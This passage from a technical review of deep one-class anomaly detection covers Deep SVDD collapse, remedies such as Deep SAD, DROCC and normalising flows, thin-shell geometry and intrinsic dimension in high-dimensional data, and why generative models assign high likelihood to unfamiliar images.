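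These rules are easy to break by accident. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard mean and spread, usually also adds a learned constant that acts as a bias. *Time-domain anomalies in solar and stellar flares* (2026) describes a Deep SVDD detector for light curves that leaves out the batch-normalisation layers of the network it adapts. A constant can also come from the data. If a border pixel equals 1 in every image, a unit connected only to that pixel acts as a bias.

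The rules also restrict what the network can learn. Without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles a ReLU network's output, so the network cannot map both an image and a copy twice as bright to a non-zero centre. The rules may not be enough, either, as *DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) states that such precautions often fail in practice.

### A small sphere does not show that the data were compact

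The training objective pulls together the representations of almost any dataset, so finding the representations of normal data close together after successful training does not confirm the concentration assumption. If a network shrinks all distances from the centre tenfold, the distance term falls a hundredfold, but the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same because the distances of anomalies shrink too. Evidence for the assumption would have to show that normal representations are compact compared with those of other inputs, which the loss does not measure.

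*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes the contraction in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, the entropy is

$$\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2),$$

so reducing the variance of the representations reduces their entropy. This quantity has no minimum and falls towards minus infinity as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Pretraining the network as an autoencoder encourages it to retain information about the input, but once Deep SVDD training begins, no term in the loss protects that information.

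A network can also fail without collapsing. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, consider standard Gaussian data in $d>2$ dimensions and a map that places each input $x$ (except zero) at distance $1/(\alpha\|x\|)$ from the centre. The average squared distance is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\|x\|^2}\right] = \frac{1}{\alpha^2(d-2)},$$

which is 0.00125 for $d=10$ and $\alpha=10$, and approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows. Yet the less probable an input is, the closer it lies to the centre, so the detector ranks inputs backwards. The example leaves out weight decay and shows only that the distance term permits such a map. It doesn't show that training would find one.

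### Adding a term to the loss

In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) tried two additions to the loss because they wanted to keep bias terms, which they considered useful for learning good features.

One is a penalty on low variance. For a batch of inputs with $p$ features each, it equals

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \delta - \frac1p\sum_{q=1}^{p}\mathrm{Var}_q\right),$$

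where $\mathrm{Var}_q$ is the variance of feature $q$ within the batch. A collapsed network has no variance and pays the full $\delta$. The threshold $\delta$ starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every three epochs, so after twelve epochs it is 0.00001 and permits near-collapse. Chong and colleagues lowered it because a fixed threshold that prevented collapse could severely hinder feature learning. The penalty also looks only at the average, so one feature with a large variance can satisfy it while all the others are constant.

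The other addition is a noise term, for which an extra linear layer is trained to predict several random yes-or-no labels for each input. A classifier has to separate inputs with different labels, so changing the labels at every step is meant to keep inputs apart in many directions. On average, however, the noise term does not penalise collapse. Yes and no are equally likely, so the best possible prediction is 50%, which gives an average loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per label, and a collapsed network can make that prediction as well as any other. Any protection must come from the random changes that individual batches make to the representations.

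The tests used a standard image network that was already trained on other photographs. In one test, a single CIFAR-10 class was normal. In the others, all unaltered images were normal and the anomalies were copies with random coloured strokes drawn over them. These tests used CIFAR-10, the photographs of VOC2012 and the paintings of WikiArt. The AUROCs with the one-class objective were:

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-10, strokes | VOC2012, thick strokes | WikiArt, thick strokes |
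|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 67.9% | 85.7% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| Biases | 67.7% | 85.1% | 76.5% | 83.4% |
| Biases and noise | 68.6% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Biases and variance penalty | 67.6% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 78.5% |

Noise gave the more consistent gains, though most were small compared with the variation between runs. At the low learning rate used for these results, the network with biases and no safeguard did about as well as the one without biases, or better.

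The learning rate mattered more. At the higher rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the standard network and both regularised versions mapped every input to a single point. For these runs, Chong and colleagues report the AUROC of the best network before the collapse, which they chose using a validation set containing anomalies. A user without labelled anomalies couldn't choose when to stop training this way. Their weighting scheme may contribute to the collapse. It steers the added term towards half the size of the distance loss, so the push against collapse weakens as the representations contract.

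Another option is to train an autoencoder and add its reconstruction error to the distance loss, as DASVDD and several other methods listed by Abu Zaid and colleagues do. If the encoder collapses, the decoder receives the same vector for every input and can at best output the average training image. The reconstruction error then equals the full variance of the data, so collapse raises the loss. This encourages the encoder to preserve information about the input, but it doesn't fix the scale of the encoder's output. The encoder can divide its output by 1,000 and the decoder can multiply it by 1,000 again, which makes the distance term almost vanish without changing the reconstruction. Goyal and colleagues also object that reconstructing a whole input is harder than deciding whether it is normal.

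### Giving the network something to keep away

Collapse is attractive because every training example belongs at the centre. Deep SAD, the method of *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adds a small set of labelled examples, some of which do not. With $n$ unlabelled and $m$ labelled examples, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2 \;+\; \frac{\omega}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\tilde d_j^{\,2}\big)^{y_j},$$

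plus weight decay. Here $d_i$ and $\tilde d_j$ are distances from the centre, $\omega$ is a weight, and $y_j$ is $+1$ for a labelled normal input and $-1$ for a labelled anomaly. An anomaly therefore contributes the inverse of its squared distance, which is 100 at distance 0.1 and 10,000 at distance 0.01.

Suppose that one training example in a hundred is a labelled anomaly, $\omega=1$, and all distances are 1. If the network multiplies every distance by $a$, the loss becomes $0.99a^2 + 0.01/a^2$. This is lowest at $a\approx0.32$ and grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero, so even a few labelled anomalies keep the network from shrinking every distance to zero. Subtracting an anomaly's squared distance is simpler, but it caused training to diverge because pushing anomalies further out always lowered the loss.

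Exact collapse is now impossible, but in principle the network could learn to recognise only the labelled kind of anomaly and send everything else to the centre. The results of Chong and colleagues suggest that this needn't happen. With labelled anomalies from just one of the nine other classes, average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.9% to 80.9%. On VOC2012, the AUROC for pictures with strokes rose from 73.6% to 94.3% when they added about 635 pictures with scrambled blocks as labelled anomalies. However, the validation set used to select the final network contained thicker strokes, so strokes were not entirely new to the procedure.

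When no labelled anomalies exist, the training procedure can make them. DROCC (deep robust one-class classification) relies on the assumption that normal data lie on a manifold, a curved surface of much lower dimension than the data space, and that the training set covers it well. Most points more than a small distance $r$ from a training input should then be anomalies. After some initial training on normal data alone, Goyal and colleagues proceed as follows:

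1. Add random noise to a training input.
2. Change the noise step by step so that the network becomes more confident that the result is normal.
3. After each change, rescale the noise so that its length stays between $r$ and $\gamma r$, where $\gamma$ is usually 2.
4. Update the network to classify the original input as normal and the altered one as an anomaly.

A constant network must give a normal input and an artificial anomaly the same probability $q$ of being normal. If the two inputs have equal weight, the loss per pair is $-\log q - \log(1-q)$, which is at least $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. A network that separates them can bring this loss close to zero. DROCC also avoids filling the whole data space with artificial anomalies, because it generates them only near normal data and where the network is most likely to be wrong.

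The drawback is that $r$ now defines what counts as an anomaly. If a harmless change of lighting moves an image by more than $r$, the network may learn to reject it. Goyal and colleagues report that their search did not produce normal inputs in practice, and they give the artificial anomalies a lower weight as a precaution. They found DROCC up to 20% more accurate than methods such as Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports an advantage for DROCC on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 73.8% against 64.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, DROCC did worse, at 84.3% against 90.3%.

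Yang and colleagues themselves return to labelled anomalies and use two spheres with the same centre. Normal inputs should fall inside the smaller sphere, of squared radius $R^2$, and anomalies outside the larger one, of squared radius $R^2+\rho^2$. With $n_+$ normal inputs and $n_-$ anomalies, the objective without weight decay is

$$R^2-\nu\rho^2+\frac{1}{\nu_1 n_+}\sum_{\text{normal}}\max(0,\,d_i^2-R^2)+\frac{1}{\nu_2 n_-}\sum_{\text{anomalies}}\max(0,\,R^2+\rho^2-d_j^2).$$

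If every input sits at the centre and $R=0$, the loss equals $\rho^2(1/\nu_2-\nu)$, which cannot be negative because the method requires $\nu\nu_2\le1$. A network that keeps normal inputs at the centre and anomalies at squared distance 4 can reach a loss of $-4\nu$, so collapse is no longer the best solution. However, widening the margin always lowers the loss, as with the subtracted distance that made Deep SAD diverge, and only weight decay counteracts this. On two small artificial datasets, training settled after about 40 epochs.

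Placing the decision threshold between the two spheres keeps it above zero even if the smaller sphere shrinks to a point. This helps if anomalies remain outside. If the network maps every input to the same point, all inputs have the same score and no threshold can separate them.

The method's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 83.4%, well above those of DROCC and Deep SVDD, but it had much more information to train on. Its training set included 10% of the abnormal images, about 4,500 anomalies alongside 5,000 normal images, and these anomalies came from the same classes as the test anomalies. Yang and colleagues found that adding anomalies to Deep SVDD improved it even without the margin, so the higher score may not be due only to preventing collapse.

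### Charging for the loss of volume

Normalising flows protect against this collapse without needing anomalies or a reconstruction. A flow must be invertible, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same point, and its training objective penalises shrinking the space. Abu Zaid and colleagues show that for one type of flow this objective is the Deep SVDD distance term plus such a penalty.

A uniformly scaling flow has the same Jacobian determinant at every input. It consists largely of additive coupling layers, which leave part of the input unchanged and add a function of that part to the rest. This shifts points without changing volumes. Linear layers set the overall scale.

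To derive the result, let the flow $\phi$ map data to a Gaussian with centre $c$ and variance $\tfrac12$ in each of $d$ directions. Its density at $z$ is $\pi^{-d/2}\exp(-\|z-c\|^2)$. By the change-of-variables formula, the negative log density of an input is

$$-\log \hat p(x) = \|\phi(x)-c\|^2 - \log|\det J_\phi| + \frac d2\log\pi .$$

Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of this over the training data. The last term is constant, and the determinant does not depend on $x$, so what remains is

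$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 - \log|\det J_\phi| .$$

The first term is the one-class distance term, and the log-determinant takes the place of weight decay.

In one dimension, take data with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the map $\phi(x)=ax$ with $a>0$, and $c=0$. The distance term is $a^2s^2$, which on its own drives $a$ to zero. With the added term, the loss is

$$L(a) = a^2s^2 - \log a, \qquad L'(a) = 2as^2 - \frac1a ,$$

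and the derivative is zero at

$$a^2 = \frac{1}{2s^2} .$$

For data with a standard deviation of 10, $a$ is about 0.071. Making $a$ ten times smaller would reduce the distance term from 0.5 to 0.005 but raise the other term by $\log 10\approx2.3$.

At the optimum, the mapped data have variance $a^2s^2=\tfrac12$ for any $s$. More generally, if a flow can adjust its overall scale freely, the average squared distance at the optimum is always $d/2$. A small sphere is therefore no better evidence of compact data here than in Deep SVDD. The information about the data's original spread is in the determinant.

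The equivalence covers only networks that are invertible and scale uniformly. An ordinary Deep SVDD network compresses its input, for instance from the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 128, so its Jacobian has no determinant. The result therefore doesn't mean that Deep SVDD estimates a density.

For a uniformly scaling flow, a lower estimated density always means a greater distance from the centre, so the backwards ranking described earlier cannot occur under the flow's own density. Whether distance also follows the true density depends on how well the flow fits the data. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on a mixture of two Gaussians of different shapes in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions. Only the uniformly scaling flow's distances consistently followed the true density up to 128 dimensions. A similar flow with a variable determinant did so in lower dimensions but failed at 128. Deep SVDD's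 distances looked almost random in low dimensions, and its representations formed separate clusters in high dimensions.

Two details qualify the comparison. The two flows estimated the density about equally well, so the variable flow's weakness shows up mainly when distance alone is its score. The experiment also selected each Deep SVDD network by its one-class loss on validation data, which favours the most contracted network.

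A flow can also fail in the opposite way, because $a^2=1/(2s^2)$ grows without limit as $s^2$ approaches zero. Suppose a border pixel has the same value in every training image. Stretching that direction a thousandfold adds nothing to the distance term and lowers the loss by 6.9, and further stretching lowers it more. A new image in which the pixel differs by only 0.01 would then land 10 units away, adding 100 to its squared distance. This failure is called an exploding determinant. To counter it, Abu Zaid and colleagues place a Gaussian prior centered on zero on the log of the determinant, which makes extreme scales improbable.

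If the determinant can vary from place to place, it can also explode locally. In flows that combined variable scaling with general linear layers, Abu Zaid and colleagues traced repeated training failures to this problem, and limiting the scaling factors did not fully fix it. They saw no such failures in their uniformly scaling flows, which gave more stable results on industrial-inspection images.

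### How to detect collapse

The training curve cannot reveal collapse, because a loss near zero looks like success. The false alarm rate can also look correct. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of the scores shrinks along with them, so about 95% of held-out normal inputs still fall below it, even if the scores differ only by tiny numerical amounts.

A better check is to measure the variance of the representations on inputs not used in training, including both normal data and deliberately strange inputs such as noise or scrambled images. This requires no labelled anomalies. Low variance on normal data alone is weak evidence of collapse, since training is supposed to produce it. But if the features hardly vary across the whole mixture, compared with their variance before training, the network has probably collapsed. It also helps to check each feature separately, because one feature with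 variance 3.2 and 31 constant features have the same average variance as 32 features with variance 0.1.

The scores need a similar check, and their spread matters more than their size. A network that maps everything to a point slightly off the centre might give every input a score of 0.2, and the collapse becomes visible only when scores are compared across inputs. If held-out normal images have a median score of 0.010 and scrambled ones have a median of 0.011, the detector barely separates them. A median of 1 for the scrambled images would show a clear difference. The comparison also reveals a reversed ranking, in which the scores are well spread but anomalous inputs score lower than normal ones.

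## Does a hypersphere still describe normal data in high dimension?

Deep SVDD gives its best possible score to an input that it maps exactly to the centre of the hypersphere. This makes sense if normal data cluster around the centre, as one-dimensional Gaussian data do. But in a hundred dimensions, almost no Gaussian data lie near the centre.

### The thin shell

Let $z$ be a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions, so that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the centre is

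$$\|z\|^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2 .$$

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. The distance itself is therefore about $\sqrt d$. Near that value, a small change in the squared distance changes the distance by $1/(2\sqrt d)$ times as much, so the standard deviation of the distance is about

$$\sqrt{2d}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71 .$$

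As $d$ grows, the data move farther from the centre while the spread of their distances from it stays near 0.7, so nearly all of them lie in a shell that is thin relative to its radius. Typical distances are $10 \pm 0.7$ at $d=100$ and $100 \pm 0.7$ at $d=10{,}000$.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection*, confirmed this by simulation. The middle half of the distances ran from 2.58 to 3.54 in 10 dimensions and from 21.85 to 22.82 in 500. They also give a bound that holds for any $t\ge0$:

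$$P\!\left(\|z\| \ge \sqrt{d-2\sqrt{dt}}\right) \ge 1-e^{-t}.$$

For $d=100$ and $t=3$, the outer root is $\sqrt{100-34.6}\approx 8.08$ and $1-e^{-3}\approx 0.95$, so at least 95% of points lie farther than 8.08 from the centre. The bound is conservative, since 99% of the simulated points were farther than 8.38.

The density is nevertheless highest at the centre, as Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) point out in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*. At $d=100$, the density there is $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times the density at distance 10. But a ball of radius 10 has $10^{100}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, which far outweighs the difference in density.

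### Is an input at the centre an anomaly?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a hypersphere describes normal data poorly in high dimension. The detector accepts an input whose features are all close to zero, because it lies near the center of the sphere, even though it looks very different from the training data. Similarly, an engineer would suspect a fault if a hundred independent sensors all reported exactly their average reading at the same moment.

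A hypersphere still describes standard Gaussian data in high dimension if an anomaly is defined as a low-density input, a definition that *When lookout sees crackle* (Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner, 2026) also adopts. The density is highest at the centre, so the centre is the least anomalous point, and the points above any density threshold form a ball. The concentration of samples in a thin shell away from the centre is therefore an objection to using density as the criterion. Typicality tests start from the same objection and can also flag inputs of unusually high density.

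In practice, what matters is whether real anomalies land near the centre. If anomalies have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, their expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = d\sigma^2 + \|\mu\|^2,$$

compared with $d$ for normal data. Ferrari and Nicolodi (2026), in *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data*, derive a more general version, in which the expected score likewise splits into a change in variance and a shift of the mean. Anomalies that vary less than normal data can therefore score lower, even if their mean has moved.

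Zhang and colleagues simulated such a case in 16 dimensions. One group of anomalies had variance 0.1 and a mean drawn at random between 0 and 1 in each dimension. If those means are uniform, the expected squared distance from the centre is about $1.6+5.3=6.9$, well below the 16 expected for normal data. In the simulation, anomalies from this group did fall close to the centre. For another group, with variance 5, the same calculation gives about 85, so those anomalies are easy to detect.

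### Standardised features and a second sphere

Zhang and colleagues propose two changes to Deep SVDD, one of which concerns the shape of the data in representation space. Minimising the average squared distance to the centre does not make the representations spherical, because the features can have different variances and can be correlated. The data may then form an ellipsoid, and a spherical boundary around it leaves room for anomalies along the ellipsoid's short axes.

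Their remedy is an orthogonal projection layer. It computes the singular value decomposition $Z=U\Lambda V^\top$ of the matrix $Z$ of representations in a batch, with one row per input. It then multiplies $Z$ by $V_{k'}\Lambda_{k'}^{-1}$, where the subscript means that it keeps the $k'$ leading directions. The new features are orthogonal and have the same scale, so distance from the centre works much like the Mahalanobis distance.

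The layer also prevents one form of collapse, in which the network reduces the loss by shrinking all the representations. It cannot do this because the squared lengths of the new representations always add up to $k'$ over a batch. This fixed sum also leaves little to minimise in the distance term, which can fall only if the batch mean moves in the direction of the centre.

The other change is a second, smaller sphere inside the first. Training proceeds as follows:

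1. Train with the projection layer and a single sphere for a number of epochs (50 in the image experiments).
2. Set the outer radius $r_{\max}$ so that a small share $\nu$ of training points lies beyond it, and the inner radius $r_{\min}$ so that the same share lies within it.
3. Continue training with the loss $\max(d_i, r_{\max}) - \min(d_i, r_{\min})$ for each input, where $d_i$ is its distance from the centre. This penalises points outside the outer sphere and points inside the inner one, but exerts no pull on those in between.
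4. Score a new input by $(d-r_{\max})(d-r_{\min})$, which is negative between the spheres and positive elsewhere.

With radii of 8 and 12, for example, an input at distance 10 scores −4, one at distance 13 scores 5, and one at the centre scores 96.

The experiments covered images, tables of medical data and graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as molecules). The averages below are over all choices of normal class. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies caught.

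| Data | Deep SVDD | Projection layer, one sphere | Projection layer, two spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AUROC) | 64.8% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (AUROC) | 87.4% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Thyroid (F1) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Arrhythmia (F1) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Six graph datasets (AUROC) | 58.1% | 75.8% | 79.3% |

Most of the improvement over Deep SVDD came before the second sphere was added. The second sphere improved all 13 graph tasks, but the median gain was only 1.4 percentage points. One task, where AUROC rose from 51.8% to 73.5%, accounts for much of the average gain. The second sphere helped more without standardisation, raising the graph average from 60.6% to 71.8%.

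High dimension cannot explain all of these gains, because the thyroid data have only six features and the graph representations have eight. The results also depend heavily on $\nu$. On one task from MUTAG, a graph dataset, the two-sphere method scored 90.9% at $\nu=0.01$ and 67.7% at $\nu=0.1$, a larger difference than any gain from the second sphere in the table.

### How much volume does the inner sphere remove?

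Zhang and colleagues also defend the second sphere with an argument about volume. If a region holds the same data in less space, there is better reason to accept an input that falls inside it. Volume in $k$ dimensions is proportional to the $k$th power of the radius, so removing the inner ball multiplies the density of training points in the accepted region by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1-(r_{\min}/r_{\max})^k}.$$

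In the paper's examples, a radius ratio of 0.9 raises the density by about half in ten dimensions but by only about 1% in fifty.

The gain is even smaller for Gaussian data. In 50 dimensions, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the squared distance are 34.8 and 67.5, so the ratio of the radii is $\sqrt{34.8/67.5}\approx0.718$. The inner ball holds only about $0.718^{50}\approx6\times10^{-8}$ of the outer ball's volume, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume also lies near its surface. The volume argument is therefore weakest in the dimensions where the shell is thinnest relative to its radius.

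Adding the second, inner sphere also doubles the false alarm rate in this example, because each sphere flags a different 5% of normal data. The inner sphere is useful only if anomalies gather near the centre, since it catches practically nothing extra when they are scattered uniformly through the space.

Whether anomalies fall near the centre depends on the data and the representation. Zhang and colleagues show anomalous molecules from the COX2 dataset that did, but the representations had only four dimensions, so the thin shell is an unlikely cause. *ResAD++* (2025) applies the two-sphere idea to industrial inspection, though its measurements suggest less need for it there. The method takes features from image patches and subtracts from each the closest feature in a few normal reference images. On MVTec AD, a set of product photographs, the average absolute value of the remainder was 0.077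 for normal patches and 0.392 for anomalous ones. Three other datasets showed the same pattern. Most anomalies in these datasets therefore probably lie farther out than normal data, where a single sphere can separate them, although averages can hide exceptions.

### Sparse data and empty regions

A sphere can have empty regions away from its centre too. Zhang and colleagues consider 1,000 points in a ball of radius 5, which gives about 12.7 points per unit volume in two dimensions, 0.06 in five and fewer than 0.0001 in ten. A detector that accepts the whole ball therefore accepts many regions that contained no normal training data.

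These figures depend on the unit of length. In a ball of radius 1, the same 1,000 points give a density of 318 in two dimensions and 392 in ten, so the trend reverses. Deep SVDD can shrink its sphere freely, so sparsity is better measured relative to the sphere's radius. If 1,000 points are spread evenly through a ball in $k$ dimensions, a smaller ball that contains one of them on average has $1000^{-1/k}$ times the radius of the full ball. This is 3% in two dimensions, 25% in five, 50% in ten and 87% in fifty. Halving the smaller radius takes $2^k$ times as much data, which quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows.

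Empty regions can arise in low dimension too. In *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023) used Deep SVDD to map thyroid data to two dimensions and found a large empty area inside the circle. The training objective rewards closeness to the centre, whether or not the points fill the circle evenly.

Their own method trains one network to give the representations a chosen target distribution and a second network to reconstruct the input, which discourages the first from losing information. They tried a truncated Gaussian, a uniformly filled ball, the region between two spheres, and the surface of a sphere. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 72.2% for the full ball and 72.0% for the region between spheres. Similar scores are expected because the representations had 128 dimensions. In a uniformly filled ball of that dimension, 95%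 of the points lie in the outermost 2.3% of the radius, so the two targets are almost the same.

In these results, the anomaly score is the average distance to the nearest training points, which worked better than distance from the centre for most classes. This score can flag an input in an empty region anywhere in the sphere, as long as normal inputs lie closer to one another than to that region.

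### Distance concentration

Gaussian data in high dimension do not meet this condition. Each coordinate of the difference between two independent standard Gaussian points has variance 2, so the points are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. At $d=100$, that is about 14, while the centre is about 10 from each point. An input at the centre is therefore closer to the training data than a typical new normal input, so a nearest-neighbour method also scores it as normal.

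The distance between two such points has a standard deviation of about 1 in any high dimension. At $d=10{,}000$, nearly all pairs are between 138 and 145 apart, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest. This is distance concentration, which *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) defines as the convergence of pairwise distances to the same value as dimension increases.

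Ascarate and colleagues point out that anomaly scores concentrate as well. If a score changes by at most 1 when its input moves by one unit, then for Gaussian representations the probability that it differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-t^2/4}$ in any dimension. They argue that such short tails make normal and anomalous inputs harder to separate. They instead train an autoencoder to gather normal data around one direction on the sphere rather than spread it over the whole surface.

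Short tails can also help, because an anomaly then stands out after moving only a few units outwards. The effect of dimension depends on how many features the anomaly changes. Ferrari and Nicolodi note that many weak departures can add up to a detectable signal. A shift of 0.5 in every feature raises the expected squared distance by $0.25d$, while its standard deviation for normal data is $\sqrt{2d}$. This increase is 0.35 standard deviations with 4 features and 3.5 with 400.

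The opposite happens if only one feature changes. A shift of 3 in that feature adds 9 to the squared distance, which is 3.2 standard deviations with 4 features but only 0.3 with 400, because the other 399 features add noise. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) lists such noise features among the main difficulties of high dimension, along with the concentration of scores.

A test of whether a method resists concentration should therefore include anomalies that affect only a few features. *Forte* (2024) proposes measures based on relative rather than absolute distances and tests them in up to 200 dimensions, but its outliers are shifted by 3 in every dimension. In 200 dimensions, the outliers' expected squared distance from the centre is 2,000, compared with 200 for normal data, so this distance alone would separate them easily.

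### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

The calculations so far assume that the data vary independently in all $d$ directions, which real data rarely do. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in a vector, while the intrinsic dimension is the number needed to locate a point within the set where the data lie. A curve drawn through a room has ambient dimension 3 and intrinsic dimension 1. More formally, if the probability that a data point falls within a small distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^m$, the intrinsic dimension at that given point is $m$.

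Data can have a much lower intrinsic dimension than the space that contains it. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16 for one network's 512-dimensional face representations, and 19 for another network's 512-dimensional representations of general images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that common image datasets also have a very low intrinsic dimension relative to their number of pixels.

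A low intrinsic dimension makes the shell much thicker. Suppose 16 independent Gaussian factors, each with the same influence, generate all 512 coordinates, which have an average variance of 1. The typical distance from the centre is about 22, almost the same as for 512 independent coordinates, but the standard deviation of that distance is 4 instead of 0.7. Neighbours can also be much closer together than the average pair of inputs. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) gives low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers still work on high-dimensional data, when full concentration of distances would make them no better than guessing.

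It also limits how far the thin-shell bound applies to a trained network. Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to non-Gaussian representations if some function maps them to a $k$-dimensional Gaussian without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that such functions cannot increase intrinsic dimension, so the extension requires representations that vary in all $k$ dimensions. At $t=3$, the original bound places 95% of points farther from the center than 92% of the typical distance for a 512-dimensional Gaussian, but only farther than 37% of it for a 16-dimensional one.

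Learned features can therefore help by discarding variation irrelevant to the task, which weakens concentration. But they can also discard useful information. When Gong and colleagues compressed the 512 image features to 19, classification accuracy on 100 image classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%.

Intrinsic dimension can also vary within a dataset. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) adjusts each point's outlier score for the local dimension around that point. In tests on 393 real datasets, it tended to outperform methods without this adjustment, especially where local dimension varied widely.

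### How to check a trained detector

A histogram of distances from the centre for held-out normal data shows whether the data form a shell. If it has a narrow peak far from zero and nothing to the left, the detector accepts a region near the centre where no normal data appeared. The strange inputs from the collapse check can be added to the histogram to see whether any fall in that region. If some do, a second threshold that rejects points too close to the centre may catch enough anomalies to justify the extra false alarms.

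The histogram also gives a rough effective dimension. For Gaussian data, the mean distance is about $\sqrt{2m}$ times its standard deviation, where $m$ is the number of independent directions with equal variance. Hence

$$m \approx \frac12\left(\frac{\text{mean distance}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)^2 .$$

In the example with 16 factors, the mean of 22.3 and standard deviation of 4.0 give an estimate of about 16, even though the vectors have 512 coordinates. A second estimate is useful because a trained one-class network can produce representations that are far from Gaussian.

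Common estimators of intrinsic dimension use nearest neighbours. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours, the simplest estimate at that point is

$$\hat m = \frac{1}{\log(T_2/T_1)} .$$

The estimate is about 2.5 if the second neighbour is 50% farther away than the first, and about 20 if it is only 5% farther. An estimate from one point is unreliable, so the method combines estimates from many points.

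Schulte and Rügamer show that estimates of intrinsic dimension fall far below the true value when that value is high. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if the data extend much further along one coordinate than the rest, the measured dimension can be 1 regardless of the true dimension. Estimates also tend to rise through the early layers of image and language networks, although Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise in networks built from standard layers. A change in the estimate from one layer to the next therefore does not prove that the intrinsic dimension changed.

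One safeguard is to run the estimator on synthetic data of known dimension, with the same sample size and number of coordinates as the real data. Pope and colleagues validated their tools similarly, on artificial images whose intrinsic dimension they could control.

Schulte and Rügamer also suggest measuring how evenly the variance is spread over directions with the entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The exponential of this entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 16 when the variance is split equally among 16 directions. A curved surface can bend through many directions, so this number may exceed the intrinsic dimension, whereas nearest-neighbour estimates tend to fall below it.

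## Does a high estimated density mean that an input is familiar?

A density-based detector accepts an input if its estimated density, usually called its likelihood in the literature on generative models, is high enough. This rule can accept unfamiliar inputs. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density, but almost no data lie near it. Deep image models fail in a similar way on ordinary photographs.

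Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then computed the density of SVHN images of house numbers. They report results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.386 for the training images, 3.464 for held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for SVHN images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 between the last two averages amounts to about 3,300 bits. An average-scoring SVHN image therefore has about $10^{994}$ times the density of an average-scoring held-out CIFAR-10 image.

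A detector that flags low-density inputs ranks these two collections almost perfectly backwards. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) got an AUROC of 8.3% for the same pair with their own Glow model.

Other data gave similar results. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images averaged 2.958 bits on held-out clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers a higher density than images of the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same failure in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which gives an approximate density. In each case the whole distribution of scores shifted, so a few odd images cannot explain the averages. However, a Glow model trained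 on house numbers did not make the reverse error of giving CIFAR-10 images the higher density.

In the original Glow model, images of house numbers had a high density because of the Jacobian factor in the change-of-variables formula. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a uniformly scaling version, but house numbers still had a higher density than the training images. Density in such a flow depends only on distance from the centre, so house numbers tended to lie closer to the centre than the normal images. A hypersphere around the same representations would have accepted them too.

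### Simple images have high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result for this version to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. In one dimension, if the model is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, data with mean zero and variance $v$ have an average log density of

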